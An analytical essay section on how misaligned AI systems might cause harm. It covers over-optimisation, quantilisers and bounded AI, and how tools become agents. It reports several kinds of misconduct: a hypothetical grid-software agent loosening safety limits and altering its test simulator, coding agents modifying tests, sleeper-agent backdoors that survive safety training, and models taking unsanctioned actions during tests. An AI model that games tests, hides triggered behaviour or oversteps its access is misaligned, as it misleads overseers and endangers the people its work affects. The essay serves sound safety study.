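
Some deliberately misaligned models are closer to Chin's dormant system than the agents in these studies are, because it is hard to say what they are pursuing. Graham and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4.1 trained, like Cloud and colleagues' misaligned teacher, to write insecure code. They asked each model 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time.

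Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question on average, while the insecure-code model gave about 2.4. It described five incompatible identities when asked who it was, and it gave conflicting answers about a medical emergency. Another model, trained on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked about itself.

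These models have misaligned tendencies, but they do not seem to pursue one harmful aim across conversations. A patient could still die after following one of the bad answers about the emergency. The insecure-code model lost 16 percentage points on a school mathematics test, so its training may simply have damaged it. The results therefore don't show that a misaligned model produced in another way would be equally incoherent.

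### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control to AI systems that work well and never try to take over. In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes how this might happen if systems are trained on goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, because reported crime can also fall when victims stop reporting it. It is also easier to raise people's reported satisfaction with their lives than to help them live well.

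At first, people notice the difference and correct the measures. As AI systems take over more of the work of companies and governments, however, they also get better at producing good figures, including by influencing what people believe. The world becomes too complicated for anyone to tell whether things are really going well, and attempts at reform rely on the same kinds of measures. Christiano expects no clear moment at which people lose control. (The second part of the essay concerns systems that do seek influence.)

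*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a broader version of the argument. It points out that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. A company that wants to sell coffee therefore has to please people who have wages to spend.

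If AI replaces most human work, this connection weakens. Companies that keep close human oversight of their decisions lose to faster competitors that don't, and workers have less bargaining power. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Governments could try to protect people's share of the economy, but companies could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

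Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome in which people become richer but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In a severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. No AI needs to coordinate with others or betray its owner for this to happen, and the researchers say that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

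The scenario depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. The political part of the argument is also open to doubt, because governments spend heavily on children and pensioners even though children and many pensioners do no paid work. This is weak reassurance, since most of them have working relatives or votes, and nobody has seen what a government does when hardly anyone's work matters to it.

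### Whether markets supply the missing optimisation

A defender of the three-factor claim could reply that the economy is the optimiser in gradual disempowerment. If one company refuses to replace its managers with AI, a competitor replaces its own and takes the first company's customers. The economy moves towards the same result even when many companies resist, which makes it an optimising system by Flint's definition. It also has enormous influence, and in this scenario its results conflict with what people want. All three factors are present, but in the economy rather than in any one AI.

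This reply saves premise 1, at least if the premise applies to whole economies, but it undermines the practical advice. A developer can remove optimisation from a model but not from the market that uses it. As with the image classifier in the self-driving car, a developer who assessed only the model would miss the danger.

The reply also needs a limit. People nearly always install software for some purpose, so if any nearby purpose counted as the missing optimisation, almost no accident could be a counterexample. A reasonable limit is to count a surrounding process only if it steers towards the harm or towards something that brings the harm with it. Competition that rewards replacing people meets this condition. The Knight Capital accident doesn't, because the firm was trying to make money and its software wasn't steering towards a loss.

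Neither Christiano's scenario nor Kulveit and colleagues' is a clear case of harm from dormant AI. Christiano's systems push hard towards measurable targets, and the systems in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario would have to plan well to outcompete the managers and investors they replace. Many of these systems might do exactly what their owners want. The scenarios are therefore better evidence that aligning individual systems isn't enough than that aimless systems are dangerous. They also fall outside Chin's original claim, which excludes failures involving many actors. Chin later classified gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, with no single agent or event responsible.

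A clear counterexample would be a misaligned model that pursues nothing, is used in many critical systems, and kills millions of people through a shared fault. There is no known case. The model would need far more influence than Knight's software had, and the harm would have to happen before people could switch the model off, or continue because they could no longer manage without it. Lacking a goal does not rule this out. Suppose the same model controlled most of a continent's power stations and misread an unusual cold spell as a reason to shut them down. Restarting a large grid can take days, during which millions of people might have no heating. To show that such a model is safe, its developer would have to test what happens when every copy stops or makes the same error at once, and whether people could still run the power stations without it.

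## How much optimisation makes a misaligned system dangerous

Most AI systems fall somewhere between a classifier that pursues nothing and a paperclip maximiser that pursues its goal without limit. If danger grows with optimisation strength, a developer could keep optimisation below the level at which harm begins rather than remove it completely. Chin's advice to hinder optimisation makes sense only if such a level exists and developers can stay below it.

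### Pushing an incomplete goal too far

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose goal leaves out some of what its designer cares about. The example is a program that recommends content on a website. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and judges an outcome by adding up the four amounts. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the amounts can't add up to more than 100. The program's goal includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

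Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the program shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four amounts are 5. But the program's own score can still improve, so it continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14.1, less than the starting total.

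The loss is modest here because I assumed that diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a system that keeps improving its score as far as it can will eventually push the designer's total below any level you care to name, under two conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.)
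- At least one of the omitted things can become bad enough before it reaches its minimum.

The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Each further gain in revenue is worth less to the designer relative to the attention it uses up, until giving up more attention for revenue is no longer worthwhile. The result doesn't depend on how the system searches.

The theorem describes what happens in the end, so a developer can't use it to predict when the total will start to fall. It also assumes that the system can bring about any possible state, which amounts to unlimited influence. A real recommendation program could make its website dull, but it couldn't drain a river, however much it optimised. How much optimisation is dangerous therefore depends on how much influence the system has over the things its goal leaves out.

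Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to keep everything the goal omits exactly as it is, which is hard when nobody can list it all. The other is for the designer to update the goal regularly so that it always covers whatever currently matters most. They prove that updating works if the system doesn't waste resources, lets the designer change its goal, and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react. In this model, a strong optimiser can be useful as long as its designer can correct it in time, so the danger may depend more on how fast the system changes the world than on how strongly it optimises.

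### Measuring the turning point

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) looked for the turning point in language models. They treated a large model's ratings, instead of human judgements, as the true quality of an answer. They then trained smaller models to imitate those ratings and optimised a language model against the smaller models' imperfect scores.

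One of their methods was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers to a question and the scoring model picks the one it rates highest. To measure how far this moves the model from its usual behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n it is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true quality, compared with the starting model, closely followed the formula:

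quality = d(a − bd)

Here a measures how quickly quality improves at first, and b measures how quickly the scoring model's errors reduce that improvement. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, these points are d = 5 and d = 10. Beyond the second point, the chosen answers are worse than ordinary ones, even though their scores are still rising.

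Nobody would reach that peak by this method, since a d of 5 requires about 200 billion answers to each question. But if the scoring model were worse and b were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers. The safe amount of optimisation therefore depends on the quality of the score as well as the strength of the search, and a developer who can't measure true quality can't tell where the peak is.

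Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(a − b ln d), and moved the model much further from its starting point for a similar improvement. The same divergence can therefore represent different amounts of optimisation depending on the method, so a limit that is safe for one may be wrong for another.

The experiment clearly demonstrated over-optimisation, but the only damage was bad answers. It doesn't show that further optimisation would have led to anything worse than useless text, since the model could only write.

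### From bad answers to catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to explain in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how over-optimisation could become catastrophic even though most known examples have done little harm. They study goals that score outcomes rather than actions, and compare two kinds of AI. The first knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies on the floor. The second understands the world perfectly and maximises an arbitrary goal. They expect the second to do far worse, and define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between the two AIs' results.

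Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The agent gets a higher score for having fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. Both changes improve its score and make a serious blackout more likely. An agent that made random changes would probably not get any of them accepted. Marklund and colleagues compare the altered simulator with 2026 reports of coding agents that modified tests to improve their results.

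The designer could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but there are too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much information about the designer's wishes a safe goal must contain:

information in bits ≥ D / p

D increases as acceptable outcomes become rarer among those that an arbitrary goal would produce. The other quantity, p, is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the single easiest outcome to achieve if it tried. A small p makes the goal harder to specify because the designer has to describe many acceptable outcomes in case most turn out to be unattainable.

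The theorem alone doesn't show that safe goals are out of reach. Suppose the best possible outcome has a value of 1, anything below 0.5 is a catastrophe, and an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, allowing for some variation. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 million bits, which is about 0.3 megabytes and much less than an ordinary training set. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by assuming that a single acceptable outcome takes terabytes to describe and that the designer needs millions or billions of them, but nobody has measured either number for a real system.

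The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is unrealistic, because a person who objects to poisoning one river will object to poisoning the next. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalisation for later work.

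They conclude that the danger comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence", but their definitions partly guarantee this, because an outcome counts as catastrophic only if it is at least as bad as the result of acting without knowledge. In the grid example, people still run the grid if the agent does nothing. The conclusion would not hold for a program already driving a car round a bend, where random steering would be fatal.

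Their last theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited optimisation. The AI maximises:

λ × expected score − KL divergence from uninformed behaviour

A larger λ means more optimisation pressure. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can supply, some goal and some λ above zero give better results than no optimisation. The theorem requires that some of the equally promising ways of acting without knowledge are in fact better than others. This supports the idea of a useful middle level of optimisation, at least in their model. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find a suitable λ before the AI has acted.

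### Quantilisers

A *quantiliser* limits optimisation in a way that provides some guarantee even if its goal is badly wrong. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a 2016 paper, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines it compactly. A quantiliser starts from a *base distribution*, the probability of each action in ordinary circumstances, for example if a person were doing the job. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses among them at random in proportion to their ordinary probabilities. With q = 0.01, it chooses from the top 1%.

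The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let P(x) be the ordinary probability of action x, and Q(x) the probability that the quantiliser chooses it. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q, so it has to divide their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. An action that it discards has a probability of zero. For every action, then:

Q(x) ≤ P(x) / q

Now let h(x) be the harm that action x would do, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(x) and adding up over all the actions gives:

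expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary actions

The proof doesn't use the goal at all, so the limit holds even if the quantiliser ranks the most harmful actions first. Suppose ordinary actions cause a disaster once in 100,000 times:

| Share kept (q) | Optimisation in bits | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1 in 10,000 |
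| 0.01 | 6.6 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | Certain |

With q = 1 the system doesn't optimise and behaves as people ordinarily do. That behaviour still leads to disaster one time in 100,000, so removing optimisation can't reduce the risk below that rate.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It can choose a disastrous answer only if at least one of the n answers is disastrous, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance for a single answer. Choosing the best of 100 answers therefore has the same limit on the chance of a disastrous answer as a quantiliser with q = 0.01.

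Restricting the KL divergence, which is common in training language models, is much weaker protection. Suppose a model ordinarily causes a disaster one time in 100,000, and training raises this to one time in ten without changing anything else. The divergence is only about 0.83, because it averages over all the model's behaviour, nine tenths of which has hardly changed. A quantiliser with the same divergence would have a q of about 0.44, so it could cause a disaster at most once in about 44,000 times. Keeping a model close to its starting point on average therefore doesn't rule out a large increase in one rare and terrible action.

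### What quantilisers can't do

The limit applies to a single decision. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 per decision, a quantiliser that makes 1,000 independent decisions could have a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. It could instead choose all 1,000 decisions together as one sequence, but ordinary sequences of that length already end in disaster about 1% of the time. The quantiliser's risk could be up to 100 times higher, which is nearly 100%, so the limit would guarantee almost nothing.

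The same proof shows that the benefits are limited too. If only one ordinary plan in a trillion would cure a disease, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will find such a plan at most once in ten billion attempts. A good chance of finding one would require a q so small that the limit on harm became meaningless. Quantilisers are therefore best suited to doing ordinary work somewhat better than usual, not to making the breakthroughs that people hope to get from very strong optimisers.

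*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method with picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely to be safe even though nobody has inspected the apples, whereas a hard search might choose only among bad ones. But the paper also raises the problem of where a trusted base distribution would come from. Records of what people did in one job may be a poor guide to another, and an action that is safe when one person takes it occasionally may be dangerous when a million copies of an AI take it at once.

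*Embedded Agency* also warns that lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. A company whose quantiliser has worked well at q = 0.01 will be tempted to try 0.001. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies quantilising agents with a faulty reward signal, leaves open how an agent could adjust its own cut-off as it learns. If a quantiliser builds other systems, it also has no special reason to make them quantilisers.

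Choosing at random from the top-ranked options, as a quantiliser does, doesn't necessarily remove the tendency to gain power either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes quantilisers among the decision rules that have this tendency for most goals. If most of the available outcomes require power, then most goals will rank many such outcomes highly, and a random choice from the top will often pick one of them. This is a serious problem when the base distribution is spread evenly over everything the system could bring about, but less so when it consists of things clerks do at work, which rarely involve seizing control.

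### Satisficers

A *satisficer* accepts any option that is good enough. Chin's bow tie lists satisficing as one of its barriers against optimisation. A satisficer that has to obtain 100 paperclips could order a box and stop, whereas a maximiser would keep acquiring more.

A "good enough" standard allows extreme plans as well as modest ones. Turning the planet into paperclips also produces at least 100 of them, so a satisficer needs another rule to make it prefer the box. If its programmers tell it to take the first acceptable plan it finds, its safety depends on the order in which it searches. A quantiliser avoids this problem because if people would hardly ever consider a plan, it is correspondingly unlikely to choose it.

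A limited goal can also lead to unlimited effort if the AI keeps trying to make sure it has achieved it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI that has made the required number of paperclips but can never completely rule out a mistake in its count, so it keeps acquiring resources to check again. Programming it to stop at 99% confidence would be an improvement, but it might still reach 99% by a dangerous method. A satisficer might also build a maximiser to make the paperclips, since a maximiser would easily make the required number.

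*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops a more careful version. The user sets a target range for several measures, and the agent looks for behaviour whose expected results fall inside it. Many courses of action usually meet the target, so the agent can choose a cautious one. The approach still depends on which measures the user includes. An agent with targets for paperclips and cost could meet both while polluting a river, just as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's program neglects well-being.

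Programmers can also remove dangerous options before the search begins. *Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes*, a post with guidelines for programmers, recommends listing permitted options rather than forbidden ones. For instance, a thermostat that can only turn the heating on or off needs no rule against lighting a fire to warm the house. This works well when the options are so few, but nobody can list in advance every acceptable plan for running a company.

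### Bounded AI

Another approach is to let a system optimise strongly but only in one field. *Bounded AI might be viable* (Mateusz, 2025) proposes building systems that are very capable in the ways their work requires and incapable in the ways that would let them escape control. Mateusz conjectures that there is a "Goldilocks Zone" of capabilities, in which a system could deliver the main benefits of superintelligence without the risk of catastrophe.

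For example, an AI laboratory assistant could search the literature for possible drugs, design experiments and test the drugs on tissue grown in a dish. It would need to understand chemistry, but not human psychology or computer engineering, which it might use to manipulate people or copy itself elsewhere. A person or a simple program would approve each experiment before it began. The developer would have to state how large the system's effects could be and how easily people could interrupt them, both in the laboratory and outside it.

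The protein model AlphaFold is the best evidence that such systems can be valuable. Mateusz also points out that the general models of early 2025 had very uneven abilities. OpenAI's o1, for example, could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. This unevenness is much weaker evidence because nobody designed it, so it can disappear in the next model. Mateusz acknowledges that it is unclear how long it will last.

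A more basic problem is that useful and dangerous abilities often can't be separated. Mateusz calls fields where this is true "high-risk", and gives software engineering and medical research as examples. An assistant that understands how a molecule affects the heart could design a poison as well as a medicine, even if it knew nothing about psychology. A programmer who is good at finding security flaws can repair or exploit them. In such fields the zone may be very narrow or may not exist.

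Mateusz also lists ways a system could get round its limits unnoticed, such as reasoning within a single forward pass or hiding messages in ordinary text. The proposal rules out fields that people understand too poorly to set limits, including most of the work of automating alignment research, which is one of the jobs for which people most want a safe and capable AI.

A commenter asked how bounded AI differed from *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. Mateusz replied that a bounded system would not be powerful enough to need full corrigibility. The reply is reasonable if the limits hold, but then everything depends on measuring them correctly. (The commenter also objected that somebody else would build a more powerful AI anyway, which is a problem for every proposal to build weaker systems.)

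### A safety judgement that rests on weakness

Developers already rely on limited capabilities when judging whether their models are safe. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed. It then argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop harm from milder forms.

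In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July. But their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they relied much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

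The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or removed parts of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers did not change their conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

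This is a judgement about degree. Anthropic's models can plan and use tools, so they are neither dormant nor sponges, but the reviewers only had to believe that the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe even if misaligned. That judgement can be sound even if nobody has solved alignment, but it applies only to models of about the same strength.

*Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes* quotes a test that Yudkowsky proposed for this kind of safety. The test is whether the AI would cause harm if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. If it would, only its ignorance and weakness are protecting people now. Most present systems would probably fail, as would most people, so failing is no reason to expect an immediate disaster. But a developer whose model fails has to notice when the model becomes strong enough to be dangerous. Anthropic lists several reasons that might be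 difficult. Its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, and they may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

A second review suggests there may be little warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research itself. Anthropic provided extensive non-public data for the review. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

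## How an inactive or isolated system becomes an active one

If a misaligned system is safe because it lacks optimisation or influence, it stays safe only while that factor is missing. How long that lasts depends less on the model than on what people do with it. Suppose a company runs one copy of a language model on a disconnected computer and another in an assistant that can use customers' email accounts. The two copies have identical parameters, but only the first could be a sponge. "Sponge" and "dormant" therefore describe a deployment at a particular time rather than a model. Chin allowed for this in 2022 by calling most powerful systems sponges only "for now".

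A system can gain the missing factor in several ways, and some are much harder to undo than others.

| Change | What it adds | Do the parameters change? | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrapper program runs the model in a loop | Optimisation, and often influence | No | Yes, if the developer hosts the model |
| Users add tools, accounts or memory | Mostly influence | No | Yes, by withdrawing access |
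| The developer trains the model further towards goals | Optimisation | Yes | Yes, by going back to the earlier version |
| The developer publishes the parameters | Nothing by itself, but others can then add either factor | No | No |
| An input triggers hidden behaviour | Harmful conduct that was absent before | No | Only after somebody notices |

### Wrappers, tools and memory

A wrapper is an ordinary program that sends text to a model and does something with the reply. A very simple one can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent:

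1. Send the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far.
2. Ask it for the next action.
3. Carry out that action.
4. Add the result to the record and go back to step 1.

The model still only continues a text, but the loop can optimise, and the loop's planning may be spread over hundreds of replies. A test of how far ahead the model plans within one reply therefore gives no upper bound on how far ahead the loop can plan.

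Memory can matter as much as tools. The model in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* can produce only the equivalent of about ten seconds of coherent human thought at a time. The programs it starts mostly repeat one another's work until one of them starts recording results in a database. After that, many short pieces of thinking can contribute to a long plan.

A model might also propose the wrapper. *Tools want to become agents* argues that when people ask a tool for the best plan using the resources they control, the tool is one of those resources. A plan that puts a fast and capable AI in charge will often be better than one that relies on staff. The argument works only if the system has information that it is available, and users can rule out such plans if they think to do so.

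OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, and by the end of the month a developer had published Auto-GPT, a free program that ran the model in a loop to pursue a goal set by the user. Auto-GPT often got stuck and repeated itself, so it did little harm. But the weakness was largely in the model, and anyone can put a better model into the same program. A routine upgrade can therefore make a system a stronger optimiser without anybody deciding to build an agent.

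Influence can grow in equally small steps. A user who connects an assistant to an email account may only want help with replies, but the account probably also receives password-reset messages for other services. The connection therefore expands what Sharkey and colleagues call the assistant's reachable capabilities by much more than the user intended.

### Further training

Training can turn a predictor into an optimiser. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) gives the example of AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of human Go players, which took it to about professional level. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from the results.

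Developers of language models follow a similar order, first training a model to predict text and then using reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. A finding that the first version pursues nothing is weak evidence about the second, even if customers know both by the same name. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, claims that AIs become more "driven" as they are trained to be more effective.

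Training could plausibly make an inactive system active by rewarding it for completing tasks. An agent that tries another method after a failure will complete more tasks than one that gives up, so this reward favours persistence. A persistent agent is still far from having an aim of its own, and customers want persistence from an assistant that books travel. But it can also lead an agent to bypass a restriction that its developer meant it to respect, unless training also rewards stopping at the restriction.

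### Published parameters

A developer that hosts a model can cut off a customer who misuses it. Once the developer publishes the model's parameters, also called weights, anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies. Each person with a copy decides whether to add tools, train the model further or remove its safeguards.

Suppose 10,000 people download a model, and each has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of connecting it to something dangerous. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

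1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

Isolation therefore cannot make a published model safe, so its safety has to come from its weakness or good aims. Its weakness has to be judged against future wrappers as well as current ones, because copies of the model will still exist when somebody writes a better wrapper. Publishing also benefits safety, because outsiders could not have run most of the experiments on planning in rhymes and mazes without access to the models' parameters.

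### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A model can also become harmful without any change to the model or its tools. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well in ordinary use and badly when a prompt contained a certain cue, such as a particular year. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could make the problem worse, because it taught them to recognise the real cue more precisely.

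The researchers deliberately introduced such behaviour to test whether it would last, so their result doesn't make it likely that ordinary training would produce it.

Later work was somewhat more encouraging. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers reported that a very simple probe of the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. They cautioned that the probe's success might be a side effect of how they had built the models, so it might miss a model that became deceptive in some other way. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news from after their training ended. Ordinary safety training removed this behaviour more easily than misbehaviour triggered by simpler cues, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

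Testing alone is a poor way to find a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in a fraction f of prompts, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. If it appears once in a million prompts, 10,000 tests will miss it 99% of the time, but a service that answers 100 million prompts a day would receive it about 100 times a day. More tests would help find that trigger, but not one that depends on the date, because it may appear in no prompts before a certain day and in all of them afterwards.

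The word "dormant" is most misleading in this case. Carlsmith would call such a model practically aligned as long as the cue never appears, but its developer can prevent the cue from appearing only if they know what it is.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Most of these changes happen because somebody wants them. Gwern's 2016 essay argues against the idea, which Karnofsky defended in 2012, that developers could avoid danger by building only tools. It makes one argument about economics and another about intelligence.

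The economic argument is that people slow AI down. Under Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for a share h of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. If a trader's approval takes half the time, a faster algorithm can at most double the speed. Gwern thinks this is why Knight Capital had so few people in a position to stop its software quickly.

The pressure to drop human checks grows as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes an hour to do a task and a person takes ten minutes to check it. Dropping the check saves only a seventh of the time. If a later AI does the same task in one minute, the check takes ten of the eleven minutes, and a company that drops it will finish the task eleven times as fast as one that doesn't.

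The checks may also become less useful. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves. Later, players mostly picked among moves the programs suggested, and from about 2007 human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. This is good evidence about chess, where every result is a clear win, loss or draw, but weaker evidence about work in which the person's job is to notice that the AI has the wrong goal.

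The second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. A classifier that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would learn far more from another cat photograph than from another dog photograph. On a simple problem where a learner given random examples needs about 1/ε of them to reach an error rate of ε, a learner that chooses its own needs only about log(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand, ignoring constant factors. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by declining to act, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help.

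These two arguments concern different factors. Working without approval gives a system more influence, whereas choosing training examples or deciding how long to think makes it a stronger optimiser and need not affect anything outside the computer. A developer could in principle let the system make those choices and still keep a person in charge of every action. But the result would be a sponge, and the better it optimised, the more its owner could gain by connecting it to the outside world.

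K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the opposing view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no one service needs every ability. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. One service can be developing new services, so AI could improve quickly without any agent that rewrites itself. Developers could also test the parts separately and have competing systems check one another's work.

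Drexler still expects agents to exist. In a talk published by EA Global (2018), he said that they "are not central, they are products". A company might buy an agent that manages its warehouse, but it would have no practical need for one that pursues open-ended goals across every field.

Drexler also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, and that advanced services would make such agents easier to build. He thinks people probably will build them unless somebody actively prevents it, because so many want to. Linked services might also start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. Drexler therefore makes a strong case that people could get most of the value of AI without general agents, but Premise 3 requires the much stronger claim that they will refrain from building them.

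### The record from 2022 to 2026

When Chin wrote, the best-known language models returned text and the best-known image models returned pictures. Chin judged that most powerful systems were sponges, which was roughly right about direct influence but went out of date within about three years.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents that were available to the public at the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to be able to change things outside the conversation and make at least three tool calls in a row without help. Of the 30, 24 had first appeared or gained major new abilities to act in 2024 or 2025. ChatGPT, which began in 2022 as a program for conversation, was among the older products that gained such abilities later. (The index can't be compared directly with its predecessor, *The AI Agent Index* by Casper, Bailey and colleagues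 (2025), which included more systems under looser criteria.)

Staufer and colleagues rated autonomy from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only watches. Browser agents, which click and type on websites, worked at levels 4 and 5. ChatGPT Agent ranged from about level 1 for a simple question to level 4 for actions on the web, all in the same chat window. A one-sentence request can therefore turn it from an inactive system into an active one, and the user may not realise that the request will lead to real actions.

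Nearly all of the 30 agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The same model can therefore run both a harmless chat and an agent with access to a company's records. Yet only four of the agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than of the model it used. Four ran on their own with no documented way for a user to stop them.

The index left out agents built for a single field, so it doesn't settle the dispute between Gwern and Drexler. Some of its 13 business agents look quite like Drexler's services. HubSpot's agents, for example, mostly work inside a company's own databases, which limits what they can affect. But customers can set them to start automatically when data change, with nobody approving each action.

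Models have also become much better at long tasks. METR measures this with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had been about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the report the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

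The 27-hour figure measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can be left alone. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. They do worse on messy work without clear criteria for success. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, although the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore better established than any single figure, and it matters here because a loop that failed with the models of 2023 may work with their successors.

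Consumers now have such systems. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had made its personal agents, called Dots, available to $20-a-month subscribers. Once a user connects the necessary accounts, a Dot can send email and buy things. It can also act without waiting for a request.

Isolation has also failed in tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, reported that its models took unintended actions on real websites, with minimal impact. In four earlier incidents, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a configuration error had connected models to the internet during tests that were supposed to be offline. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access when it tested another Anthropic model. Unsanctioned actions in nine of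 the 43 runs affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The models in the cybersecurity tests were running without their usual safeguards and had been given hacking tasks, so those incidents are weak evidence of how often ordinary use goes wrong. The models also did not have to break out of a sealed computer, because people had already provided the connection. But a developer who relies on isolation has to be right that the system is isolated, and in four cases the people running the tests were wrong about this.

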